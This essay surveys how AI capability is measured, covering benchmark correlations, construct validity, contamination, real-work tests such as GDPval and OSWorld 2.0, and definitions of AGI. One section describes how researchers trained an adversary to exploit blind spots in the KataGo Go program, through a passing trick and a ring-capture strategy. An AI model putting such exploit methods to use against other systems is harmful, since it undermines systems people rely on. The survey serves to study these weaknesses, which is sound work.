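The scores can't show whether a system is generally intelligent, because they don't include the experience term in Chollet's formula. Keeping the test puzzles private stops a developer from training on them, but the developer can still generate a million similar puzzles and train on those. By Chollet's definition, a 90% score after that much practice would be weaker evidence of intelligence than 90% from a system that had never seen such a puzzle. The first results on a new kind of test are therefore the most informative, and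 each later score needs more caution.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems built for these benchmarks, reports that some systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, and treats this as support for Chollet. But the comparison measures cost, while his definition counts prior knowledge and practice. A system that is cheap to run may have had much more training. The gap shows that accuracy leaves out something important, but it doesn't show which system is more intelligent in Chollet's sense. *ARC-AGI-3* comes a little closer to his definition by counting how many actions a system needs in a game it hasn't seen before.

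### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best Go programs have been far stronger than the best human players for years. Nobody would expect such a program to write a letter, but one might expect it to reliably beat weak Go players.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by playing against itself, but the researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo, so that it learned only how to beat that opponent. The adversary could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but it couldn't see the network's internal settings. During games, it could only place stones or pass. Training the adversary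 took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. Even without search, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 player in Europe. The adversary left a few stray stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed before removing them. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules KataGo was trained on, it lost the territory around the stray stones. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and ignore them, so one could dismiss this result as a quirk of the rules.

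The next result, also from Wang and colleagues, is harder to dismiss. They added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the outcome, which blocked the trick and left KataGo about as strong as before. They then trained a new adversary against the defended version, and it exploited a different weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

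| KataGo version | Search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Defended | None | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Defended | 4,096 positions | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Original | 10 million positions | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. More search probably helped, but KataGo still lost most of the games even when it searched more than 2,000 times as many positions.

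The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs, so it didn't beat KataGo by becoming better at Go in general. Human experts also learned the adversary's strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, so the adversary's access to KataGo's network doesn't explain the result either.

A natural defence is adversarial training, in which a program learns from games against its attackers. Versions of KataGo trained this way still had the same basic weakness. A rule written against one known trick had blocked that trick, but it did not remove the wider problem either.

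KataGo lacked robustness in the strict sense, since the board, rules and aim stayed the same and only the opponent's style changed. But this opponent had searched for a weakness. KataGo would almost never meet such play in ordinary games, so the win rates don't predict how often it would fail in normal use. People also have blind spots that a determined opponent can exploit. But a professional who lost a ring of stones would presumably watch for the same attack in the next game, while the fixed copy of KataGo kept losing because it couldn't learn from its defeats.

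KataGo plays only one game, so these results apply to language models only by analogy. Wang and colleagues chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and they inferred that many other systems would be vulnerable too. That inference is reasonable but needs testing on each kind of system. The experiment does show that a system can perform far above the human level on average and still have a weakness that human experts can learn to exploit.

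### Models that do well on one benchmark do well on others

The best argument for taking narrow wins seriously is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them. If scores are normally distributed, this means that, of two models, the one that does better on one benchmark also does better on another about three times in four. The correlation is stronger than that between people's scores on different mental tests.

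Because the scores agree so well, Epoch AI combines them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* on the same scale. A standard version of the formula is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The value of *a* sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. This puts two models on the same scale even if they haven't taken the same tests, as long as other models and tests link them. The units are arbitrary. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to these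 two.

Other researchers have used factor analysis or the closely related principal component analysis. Both are used to find a small number of underlying scores that can reproduce most of the differences in a large table of results. If one such score explains 70% of the variance, most of the differences between models come from some models being better all round.

Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) analysed another large set of results. Krakauer's main analysis covered 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, science and programming. *Messier* (2026) covered agents on tasks involving programming, research, office work, graphical interfaces and software function calls.

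| Study | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 66% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | almost 70% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 75% |
| Krakauer | 90% |
| *Messier*, five groups of agent tasks | 54.8% |

The general factor explains about 40 to 50% of the variance in people's test scores, compared with Krakauer's 90% for models, so it looks stronger in models. Part of the difference is due to the number of tests. If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, one factor explains (1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K of the variance. A correlation of 0.5 gives 60% with five tests but only about 50% with a hundred. The comparison with people should therefore start from 60%, which is still well below Krakauer's 90%.

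Another part of the correlation comes from release dates. Developers improve nearly everything from one year to the next, and Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will differ on almost any task. When Krakauer subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, one component explained 77% of the variance instead of 90%. Models that are good for their age on one benchmark therefore tend to be good for their age on the others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) makes a similar correction and finds several factors, which are strongly correlated.

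Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised, but the evidence for this is weak. On four benchmarks, the share explained by one component fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The second figure is based on four models, which Krakauer accepts are too few to confirm the change.

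He also found that removing the general component made seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing it would produce an average of about −0.25 even if the models had no specialities. All five benchmarks count almost equally towards the component, so what remains is roughly each model's score compared with its own average, and a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another.

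Some studies find more than one factor. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found one large component and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second tend to be good at agent tasks but poor at vision and perhaps at maths.

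Results on agent benchmarks are less closely correlated. *Messier* found that it took three components to explain 80% of the variance across its five groups of tasks. When it compared models' ranks on individual benchmarks instead, one component explained only 25.0 to 33.5% of the variance. Gaps in the data may have lowered this figure, because models were included with results on as few as two benchmarks. Even so, a good result on one agent benchmark seems to be a weaker guide to other agent tasks than a good exam result is to other exams.

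The first of the two assumptions therefore holds fairly well for models. A developer who knows only that one model is clearly better than another at science questions should usually expect it to be better at programming too.

### A strong general factor can hide a weak spot

The second assumption doesn't follow from any of these numbers. Suppose three models and a group of people take the same two tests.

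| | Exam questions | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 10% |
| Model B | 65% | 30% |
| Model C | 90% | 50% |
| People | 70% | 90% |

Across the models, the correlation between the tests is exactly 1, and one factor explains all the variance. Model C scores highest on both tests, but it is far ahead of people on the exam and far behind them on clocks. The correlation would stay the same if every clock score were 10 points lower, because it depends on whether the same models are ahead on both tests.

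A single index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can give the same score to two models with different strengths, and it can't show a weakness that all models share if none of its benchmarks tests for it.

"General" also has a different meaning in this research than in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Ilić and Gignac cite Gignac and Szodorai's proposal that AGI should refer to the pattern of positive correlations, not to any particular level of ability. By that definition, even a group of very weak models could show AGI, just as general intelligence exists in people of every ability. To avoid confusion, Ilić and Gignac use the term "artificial general ability". They leave open whether the models show intelligence or only achievement.

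A common factor also doesn't have to come from a common ability. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical *g*, which summarises test scores, from a psychological *g*, a real capacity that causes them. Models' scores might rise together because the models share a way of solving problems, or because their developers trained them on much the same text. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, had higher general scores, though with diminishing returns. The factor may therefore partly measure how much a developer spent. It would still help predict scores on similar tests, but would be less useful for predicting whether a model can do something its developers never thought to train it to do.

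### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

A benchmark described as a test of reasoning may measure reasoning, knowledge, the ability to follow formatting instructions, or a mixture of these. A test's construct validity is how well it measures the ability it is meant to measure.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard checks: tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. The benchmarks pass the first check easily, but the strong general factor makes the second harder to pass. If a maths score predicts other abilities almost as well as it predicts other maths scores, it is weak evidence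 of mathematical ability in particular.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how benchmark makers deal with this problem. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, published up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that specialists widely accept.

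Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their test measured what it was supposed to. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, which means many of the reported differences between models could have been due to chance. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate, so these percentages are approximate. They also describe older tests, with few of the agent benchmarks that matter most in 2026.

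One of the review's examples shows how a test can be valid for people but not for models. The AIME, an American maths competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A student who solves such a problem could almost certainly solve it with larger numbers too, given more time. Language models have had trouble with large numbers, so a good AIME score wouldn't show that they could do the same.

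Faulty questions also weaken validity, though one widely quoted figure probably exaggerates the problem. Stanford HAI reports that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, are invalid. Its chart labels this figure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 questions that a detection method ranked as most suspicious. If it means that here, reviewers confirmed 21 faulty questions, far fewer than 42% of the benchmark.

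### Contamination and training towards a test

Even a valid test can mislead if its questions were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new questions of some kind, but a fifth of the test leaked and it gets all of those right. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%, and the extra 8 points won't transfer to any other task.

Outsiders can rarely prove contamination, because they can't inspect the training data. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 critics accused Meta of using specialised versions of Llama 4 to climb leaderboards and said that it might have trained the model on test data, which Meta disputed. Agents that can browse the web may also find the answers during the test, as some did on AssistantBench.

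A developer can also gain an advantage without any leaked answers. On Arena, a public website, people compare replies from two models and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI summarises an analysis by Singh and colleagues (2025), which argues that companies could test several versions of a model privately. If five versions are equally good but luck typically moves each rating by 10 points, the highest-rated one will look about 12 points better than it is. In March 2026, the top four companies on Arena were fewer than 25 points apart. Singh and colleagues also found that training on more Arena-style data improved results on tests derived from Arena, so part of a high rating may reflect practice for that format.

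Using new test questions stops a model from relying on leaked answers, but the model can still benefit from practice on similar questions. The problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad were new, so Gemini Deep Think can't have memorised the solutions that earned it 35 of 42 points. The score is good evidence of mathematical ability. But contest problems have a recognisable style, and a developer can train a model on decades of earlier ones. Teenagers who practise this way also learn to read clocks in everyday life, whereas a model learns to read them well only if its training happens to develop that skill.

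Training for tests could even strengthen the general factor. If every developer trains for the same well-known benchmarks, scores on all of them will rise together. Krakauer notes that human testing has no comparable feedback loop. *One Capability or Many?* checks how well a model's results on some benchmarks predict its result on one left out of the analysis. This check is useful, but developers may have trained for the omitted benchmark too. An unfamiliar kind of test, used before anyone can prepare for it, gives better evidence.

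In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was the top-rated model on Arena and had the best official score on the new games in ARC-AGI-3. That score was 0.50%, although the harness probably made the games harder for it. Its lead over other models did not show how far behind people it would be.

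## How do the same systems do on varied real work?

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop computer use, but completes 20.6% of the tasks on a successor test. Tasks in the original version of OSWorld-Verified typically take a person about two minutes, while the successor's median task length is about 1.6 hours.

One explanation for such a drop is that the system lacks robustness in GAIA's broad sense, meaning that it can do each kind of step but can't cope with the surprises and unresolved details of ordinary work. Another is that the test didn't provide things a new employee would also need, such as background knowledge, suitable tools, feedback or time. The difference matters because an employer can fix only the second problem, for example by supplying a missing document.

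### A phone that changes while the agent works

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a successor to GAIA from Meta, adds deadlines and new messages that arrive during the task. The agent operates a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and taxis, and the clock keeps running while the model reasons. In one scenario, the agent has to ask some colleagues who is ordering the cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

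Human annotators wrote 800 scenarios, and others checked them. A program compares every action a system takes that changes something, such as sending an email, with the actions the annotators considered necessary. On 450 runs that people had labelled, the program's verdicts matched the labels 98% of the time.

| | GPT-5, high effort | Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
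| Finding information | 79.6% | 60.6% | 57.7% |
| Carrying out instructions | 69.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |
| Ambiguous requests | 51.9% | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| Changes during the task | 40.4% | 42.1% | 17.5% |
| Deadlines | 0.0% | 8.5% | 7.3% |
| Noise | 35.4% | 31.2% | 20.4% |
| Working through other agents | 17.9% | 32.5% | 20.4% |

Deadlines produced by far the lowest scores. However, the first five rows use different scenarios, so some of the difference in their scores may come from scenario difficulty. The last two rows allow a better comparison because they reuse 160 of the original scenarios under harder conditions. For the noise test, Froger and colleagues made tools fail at random, changed the format of some tool calls and added distractions such as spam.

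GPT-5 averaged 48% over the five original categories. If the 160 scenarios are a fair sample of those categories, noise lowered its score by about 13 points and working through other agents lowered it by about 30. With noise, all three models kept about three quarters of their original success rate. In the milder fault test by Rabanser and colleagues, 14 of 15 agents kept at least 95% of theirs.

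More reasoning helped GPT-5 with most tasks but made it worse at meeting deadlines. Its score for carrying out instructions rose from 31.9% at minimal reasoning effort to 52.7% at low and 69.2% at high. Its score on deadlines fell from 5.2% to 2.3% and then to zero.

An average annotator could solve every scenario but took longer than any of the models, partly because of a clumsy interface. Froger and colleagues don't say how often people met the deadlines, so it is unclear how far GPT-5's score of zero is below human performance. The results are also old. In the summer of 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, the newest entry on Meta's leaderboard was still from September 2025.

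### Full and partial completion on a desktop computer

*OSWorld 2.0* tests newer models on 108 tasks, including filing an expense claim on an old company website. The agent has to read the rules, match receipts in an email account with bank charges and find the employee's details in an earlier claim. A new email may arrive and change what it should submit. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user, played by another language model.

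Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own work. Two other people completed each task as a check. After an agent attempts a task, a scorer, mostly ordinary code with some judgments by a language model, checks the computer's final state against an average of 27 checkpoints. The agent completes the task only if it passes all of them.

| | Tasks completed | Average partial score | Cost per task |
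|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |

A typical task that Opus 4.8 left unfinished still needed a lot of work. The tasks it completed contributed 20.6 points to its partial score of 54.8. The other 34.2 points came from the remaining 79.4% of tasks, so its average score on them was only 43%. *OSWorld 2.0* describes the gap between the first two columns as a "last mile" problem, which suggests that agents nearly finish most tasks and then fail on a detail. The averages don't support this, though some of the unfinished tasks may have been nearly complete.

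Success also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a different model, but mostly from software tasks. A time horizon measured on one kind of work can therefore be a poor guide to performance on another.

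These scores may not be comparable with later ones, which can cover different tasks. For example, *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that learn by exploring new environments, reports results on an August 2026 release of OSWorld 2.0, but only for the 82 tasks that run offline.

### Two tests of paid work

In October 2025, two groups published tests built from work that people do for a living. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test, which uses tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created from their own work. Agents have to produce things such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers, along with the client's brief and files, and gave agents the same brief.

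| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Range of work | 44 occupations | 23 categories of freelance work |
| Tasks compared | 220 | 240 |
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Judges | Experts in the occupation, without being told who did the work | Three evaluators per project |
| To pass | At least as good as the expert's work | At least as good as the freelancer's work, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
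| Best result | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |

GPT-5 scored more than 20 times higher on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. A stricter standard on the Remote Labor Index doesn't explain the gap, because both tests compare the agent's work with a professional's. The additional requirement that a client would accept the work can't explain it either. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing work on GDPval, the experts rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic and the rest at least acceptable. If GDPval required only acceptable work, GPT-5's score would therefore have been about 39% plus 71% of the other 61%, or roughly 80%.

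The kind of work explains more. GDPval consists mostly of office work, which language models do fairly well. The Remote Labor Index includes animation, architecture, product design and video games. To do this work well, an agent has to watch the video or play the game it has made and notice what is wrong. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and collecting data from the web.

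Both groups also left out some work, which affected the scores in different directions. GDPval has no tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, specialised company software or conversations with colleagues, all of which would probably have lowered the scores. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out teamwork and contact with clients, but it excludes back-end programming, which evaluators couldn't easily inspect on a website. Agents would probably have done better at back-end programming than at animation.

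The low scores on the Remote Labor Index are less precise than they look. Manus, a commercial agent, succeeded on six projects, and two competitors succeeded on five each. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would fail nearly every project. Still, the researchers checked every apparent success, and correcting wrongly rejected projects could not plausibly bring Manus's 2.5% success rate close to GDPval's 47.6%.

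Even a 39% success rate saves less time than one might expect, because someone has to check the work. On average, an expert took 404 minutes to do a GDPval task and 109 minutes to review an attempt at it. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which made it 90 times faster. Suppose the expert reviews GPT-5's attempt and redoes the whole task whenever it isn't good enough:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

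The expert then works only 1.12 times faster than without the model. The true saving could be larger, since an expert could repair a flawed report instead of starting again. It could also be smaller, because the calculation leaves out the effects of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

Both papers tested models from 2025, so neither shows how often the models of late 2026 would succeed. The contrast between them is still useful, because a claim that AI can do a certain percentage of "real work" means little unless we know how the researchers chose the work.

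### Code that passes the tests

Agents score best in software, and METR checked whether those scores overstate how useful the code is. Its study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test that OpenAI has since abandoned. A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes by AI models without knowing who had written them.

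The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this as its human baseline. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, METR would report a score of 50%, since 34 is half of 68. Without this adjustment, METR would have marked models down for rejections that human programmers also received.

After the adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than those from the automatic tests. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed. Some of the rejected code was merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke other code or did not fix the original problem, even though they had passed the tests.

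These were small jobs, with human versions that changed about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR study covered 18 tasks with much larger changes, averaging more than 500 lines, but METR's own staff judged the code and tested only one model. The newer study has better judges and a wider sample. However, the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the main remaining problem for Anthropic's later models was code quality, which had been improving.

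METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their code after a reviewer's comments. The human changes in the baseline had presumably been revised this way before the projects merged them. The study shows that passing the tests is weaker evidence of finished work than it appears, but can't show whether one round of comments would have closed the gap.

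### Research questions without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents far more time and feedback. They obtained the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables can detect that new data differ from what it has seen before. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional money for computing. One of each paper's original authors then reviewed the result as if it were a conference submission.

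The agents could do the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected mainly to the agents' judgment. The agent studying tables tested a few signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

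The reviewers may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and each had already answered the question in a different way. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But bias can't explain everything, since both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the organisers to reject them without a review.

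The study did not compare the agents with people working under the same conditions. The original researchers worked on their questions for months, and a capable graduate student with only six days might also have written a paper that deserved rejection. The result is good evidence that the agents could not do this research alone in the time they had, but weaker evidence that they did worse than a person would have in the same time.

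### A month in charge of a shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves. Anthropic published its own account, *Project Vend*.

The model found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order harmful goods, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, the model only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model to run such a business.

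None of these decisions was difficult on its own, and the model could have worked out that $100 is more than $15. But this was only one shop, run by an old model, and its customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing it. No person ran the same shop for comparison.

### Would a new employee have done better?

To find out whether agents fail for lack of context, tools or time, researchers have to supply what was missing and see whether the agents then succeed. A headline score from the Remote Labor Index or METR's review can't show this, but some of the other studies included experiments that come closer.

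The results are clearest for scenarios with deadlines. Froger and colleagues reran these scenarios, stopping the simulated clock whenever the model was reasoning. GPT-5's score rose from zero to 34.4%, so slowness alone had caused about a third of its failures. It still failed the rest with unlimited time to think. Some of those scenarios required two actions at almost the same moment, which the harness could not perform, so the model's limitations don't explain all of the remaining failures.

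A larger step budget did little for GPT-5.5 on OSWorld 2.0, where it completed about 14% of the tasks whether it could take 150, 300 or 500 steps. In the research study, both runs with Opus 4.8 ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, although the agents could check the balance at any time and kept recommending rejection in their own reviews of the paper. A person in that position would probably have run more experiments.

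Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its developer's own harness. This agent made the opposite mistake: it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper had most of the same faults, so a problem with the first harness is unlikely to explain the failures, though one repeated run can't rule that out.

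Missing context matters too. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files. It could have found some of this information by reading the files, as a careful employee would, but it could only have guessed other details, such as the format the client wanted. No people tried the shortened versions, so we don't know whether their performance would have dropped less.

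In another GDPval experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and look for errors before submitting them, but gave it no new information about the tasks. GPT-5 then inspected its work this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by 5 points. It already had the tools and the ability to check its work but seldom did so without being told. This fits a lack of robustness better than a lack of context, although long, detailed instructions fixed part of the problem.

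Anthropic's shop did much better in a second phase, with newer Claude models, better tools for tracking stock and costs, and stricter procedures. Anthropic had blamed many of the early mistakes on inadequate tools and instructions, and the improvement is consistent with that. But the models, tools and procedures changed together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

The evidence supports both explanations, for different failures. Slow responses, bad formatting and some of the shop's losses decreased when developers changed the conditions. It is harder to blame the conditions when agents ignored page limits, left budgets unspent or guessed when they could have asked, because they already had what they needed.

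A new employee also improves with experience, which a test of separate tasks can't measure. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which Epoch AI let Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro keep notes on what they learned about a complex board game. After 30 attempts, the models were no better at it. That is only one game, but if the same is true of office work, giving an agent a new employee's files and tools would not be enough for it to learn the job as the employee does.

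## Must an AI be as robust as a person to count as human-level?

An agent that ignores a page limit, or guesses when it could have asked, is less dependable than most employers would want. Whether it also falls short of "human-level" depends on what the term requires. Mialon and colleagues made the robustness of an average person a condition for AGI. In February 2026, four researchers argued in *Nature* that general intelligence does not require such a strict standard and that language models are already generally intelligent. Three others replied that the idea of general intelligence has always included reliability.

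### Success in many environments

Much of this dispute stems from an older definition in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter had examined more than 70 other definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). In their chess example, Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

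Legg and Hutter turned the definition into a formula:

intelligence = sum over all environments of (2^(−K) × V)

V is the agent's expected success in an environment, from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. Nobody can calculate K in general, so the formula is an ideal and not a practical test. To see what raises an agent's score, suppose only three environments existed, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

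| Agent | Success at K = 1 (weight 1/2) | Success at K = 2 (weight 1/4) | Success at K = 3 (weight 1/8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Steady | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| Uneven | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The specialist, which resembles Deep Blue, scores lowest, as Legg and Hutter intended. But the uneven agent, which always fails in one environment, scores higher than the steady agent, which does fairly well in all of them. This can happen because the formula is a weighted sum, so success in one environment can make up for failure in another. A reworded task counts as a slightly different environment, so an agent that can't handle new wording loses some credit, but no single failure disqualifies it.

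Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't define a human level either. They avoided a scale like IQ, which compares a person with a larger group, because some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others. Anyone who wants to call a system human-level still has to choose which people to compare it with and decide how much unevenness in its performance to accept.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

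*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Krakauer observes that most of the debate about general intelligence in AI has ignored psychologists' research on human intelligence. The paper instead starts from that research, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results.

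The framework scores ten abilities at 10 points each, and 100 points means AGI. Each ability's points are divided among its parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for finding a rule from examples, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to rules that change without warning. GPT-5 scored 7 of these 10 points, losing 2 on finding rules and 1 on adapting. The framework describes tasks instead of setting fixed questions, and people judge whether a system can do them using the best tests available at the time.

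| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall, but no higher on memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the lack of long-term memory to amnesia. They warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90 without being able to store memories, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

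Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of tools for the same reason. A developer can make up for missing long-term memory with a very large context window, or for unreliable recall with a search engine. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create a brittle illusion of generality. One could reply that people also depend on notebooks and search engines. Their more persuasive point is that a context window can't hold the weeks of accumulated experience that a long job requires.

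Robustness plays a small part in this framework. Evenness across abilities matters because a system needs full marks on all ten to reach 100, but consistency is not one of the ten. The 4 points for not making up facts come closest to measuring reliability, and both models scored zero on them. Hendrycks and colleagues do advise evaluators to try rephrased questions, mainly to catch models that have trained on the test.

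The standard is also higher than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100 points represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which takes more than a university degree. A deaf professor would lose most of the points for hearing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. If a person can miss points and still be generally intelligent, it is hard to see why a machine must have all of them.

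### The exchange in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks based their essay in *Nature* on this kind of comparison. According to an article by Johnson for the University of California, they look for strong performance in each of several domains, such as language, maths and practical reasoning. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. They also don't require a mind that works like a human one.

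Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation. They note that in a Turing test, where judges exchange text messages with a person and a machine, the judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The middle tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They conclude that leading models have reached the lower two tiers. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as adding that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

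Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Individual people have general intelligence, although they make mistakes and none of them masters everything.
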